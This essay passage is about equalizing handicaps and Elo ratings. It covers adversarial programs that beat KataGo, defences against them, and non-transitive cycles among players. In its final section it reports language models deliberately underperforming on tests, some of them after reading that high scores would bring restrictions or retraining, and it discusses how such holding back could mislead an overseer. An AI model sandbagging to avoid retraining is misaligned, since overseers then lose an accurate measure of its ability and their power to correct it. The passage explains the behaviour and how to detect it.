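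The same page describes a way to add two people's abilities, in which they answer a question independently and repeatedly until they agree. If each is right at odds of 2 to 1, their agreed answer is right at odds of 4 to 1. This works only if their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for two similar AI models.

A model can fit the data well overall even when its unit of measurement changes with level. Perline and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to records of 490 released prisoners, using nine yes-or-no facts in place of test questions. The overall fit looked good, but the easiness of six of the nine facts changed with the person's total score. A handicap formula that fits a server's games on average could have the same fault.

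### A program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

All the win rates in the tables above come from games against one opponent, and the players might rank differently against another. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, produced an extreme example by training programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead.

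An early version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon, which loses under the rules KataGo was trained on. Once Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, this version lost every game, so they trained another against the protected KataGo.

The new program wins by encirclement:

1. It makes a small group of stones that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and KataGo's own stones form a ring.
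3. The program slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% and plays elsewhere until the ring is beyond saving.

In one game, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the right moves.

The encircling program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 playouts per move, far more playouts than KataGo needs to be superhuman. But a Go novice on the research team beat the same program by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the program ranked around 17 kyu on KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games.

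### Handicaps below zero

A 17 kyu is 23 ranks below a 7 dan and would normally get 23 stones in a game against one. The encircling program needs no stones against KataGo, which is much stronger than a 7 dan. The program's win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so KataGo would need the handicap to make the games even, and the equalizing handicap for the weaker player is negative.

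People can use the method too. A Go expert among the researchers studied the program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo. The expert also gave the bot three, five and nine stones and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine stones would beat any opponent virtually every time. These few games don't show what handicap would make the two even, but taken at face value they suggest the expert would have to give the bot more than nine stones.

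Shin Jinseo received two stones against a later version of KataGo. If we ranked players by the stones they need against KataGo, the encircling program would rank above him, even though he would presumably beat the program every time.

Extra compute doesn't restore the expected order either. The encircling program still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had ten million playouts per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. If the trend continued, KataGo would need between 160 and 450 million playouts for an even score, depending on which part of the trend one extends. Even 450 million may be too few. Wang and colleagues picked five positions in which KataGo had made a losing mistake and gave it a billion playouts in each, and it chose a losing move in all five.

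A stronger program is also not always harder to exploit. After long training against the newest KataGo, the program that won by passing beat an older, weaker version only about 22% of the time. But other programs share KataGo's weakness to encirclement. The encircling program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them. People have also beaten FineArt this way.

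### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, the developers of KataGo began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from encirclement positions. By May 2023 this had worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games to a KataGo network using only 32 playouts per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 playouts.

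Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. After completing each defence, they trained a new attacker against it.

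| Defended program | Defence | New attacker's win rate | Program's playouts per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training from encirclement positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Alternating attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New Go program | Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

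The attackers in the table all use some form of encirclement. To a person, the variations look similar and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo's training against one carried over poorly to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. One attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then relies on the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 playouts.

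The defences made attacks harder. A separate attacker trained against the nine-round KataGo won 81% of games at 512 playouts but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also takes little compute, and over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But up to May 2024, the equalizing handicap for a specially trained attacker was about zero stones or less.

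The repairs have continued. Nate Morse told Lantz in 2026 that KataGo's community welcomes reports of positions the program misreads and likes to train it on them. These positions are usually very complicated fights over whether a group of stones survives.

### Cycles and the limits of Elo

The encircling program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the encircling program. This pattern is called *non-transitivity*, and no single number per player can describe it.

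It also occurs among programs that nobody trained to exploit each other. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) looked at the program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one with a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
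| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Each program beats the next one in the circle, and Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Equalizing handicaps would also fail. Each program would have to give the next an advantage, so adding up the handicaps around the circle would imply that each program has to give itself an advantage.

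Balduzzi and colleagues prove when Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates. For any three players, the odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first must multiply to 1. Here the value version beats the policy version at odds of 7 to 3, and Zen beats the value version at 3 to 2. These odds multiply to 3.5, so Zen would have to beat the policy version at 3.5 to 1, but Zen lost every game against it. Balduzzi and colleagues fix this by giving each player two numbers in addition to the rating, which is enough to predict all three winners correctly.

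In a cycle, a player's rating also depends on who else takes part. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 75% of the time. With one of each, all three get the same rating. If a second, identical scissors player joins and every pair plays equally often, rock's rating rises to about 88 points above paper's, although paper still beats rock 75% of the time. The players don't have to be exact copies for this to happen. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) counts players as clones if they perform similarly.

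Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, consider a player who narrowly beats two others, one of whom easily beats the other. For example, if player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, player 2 wins 95% against player 3, and every pair plays equally often, the Elo system rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1. That gap implies that player 2 should win 61% of their games against player 1, when they actually win 45%.

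Bertrand and colleagues suggest giving each player a strength u and a consistency v, with

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

Players with a higher v more reliably beat weaker opponents and lose to stronger ones. The formula resembles KGS's, with vᵢvⱼ in place of k.

In this model, the game is even when the two strengths are equal, whatever the values of v. If a handicap adds to the weaker player's strength, the equalizing handicap is the difference uᵢ − uⱼ and doesn't depend on consistency. The equalizing handicap can therefore be a sound measure in games where Elo differences are not, as long as there are no cycles.

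How common cycles are seems to depend on the game and the level of play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), the top's height represents strength and its width represents the number of cycles at that strength, which is greatest somewhere in the middle. Two studies of human games support this picture. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the shape in chess with more than one measure of strength, and *JiangJun* (2023) found the most non-transitivity at middle levels in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues found no cycles in the main pattern of results among strong Lichess players who had met often, while a single ranking fitted results in the strategy game StarCraft II less well.

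If cycles become rarer again at high levels of skill, comparisons between very strong players should be fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues present their attackers as evidence against this, since they beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. I think the two findings are compatible. Human records come from people who want to beat many different opponents, so they contain few strategies that work against one opponent and fail against everyone else. The lack of cycles in these records suggests that handicaps between ordinary competitors are reliable, but it can't rule out an opponent built to exploit a particular competitor.

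A practical check is to measure the handicap between each pair of three players. If A gives B two stones and B gives C three, A should be able to give C about five (after correcting for the missing half stone in Go). A large discrepancy would mean that the handicap depends on the opponent or that its units don't add up.

### Learning the handicap and holding back

Players also learn from the contest, as Shin did after losing his first game against KataGo. Some of what they learn, such as how to protect a large lead, is part of Go skill but matters much less in an even game.

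This especially affects programs with fixed settings. Wang and colleagues point out that people can play a bot many times and adjust, while the bot stays the same. A bot's server rank may therefore understate how well it would do against newcomers. To limit the effect, an organizer could use players who have never played the program or give everyone the same amount of practice.

When both sides can learn, the result depends on who trained last. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 playouts. The next attacker then usually beat that version, at least when KataGo had few playouts. The attacker would have needed a large handicap after KataGo's training but none after its own.

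A player can also hide skill, as golfers do when they inflate their handicaps. Researchers have trained language models to score badly on chosen tests while doing well on others. In other experiments since 2024, some models have deliberately given wrong answers, without being told to, after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining.

If the stronger side holds back, the contest becomes even at too small a handicap. An overseer would then seem closer in ability to the model it checks than it is. An honest player's win rate changes steadily with the handicap, so a win rate that stays near one half at very different handicaps would be a warning sign of holding back. A model that always held back by the same amount would not show this pattern.
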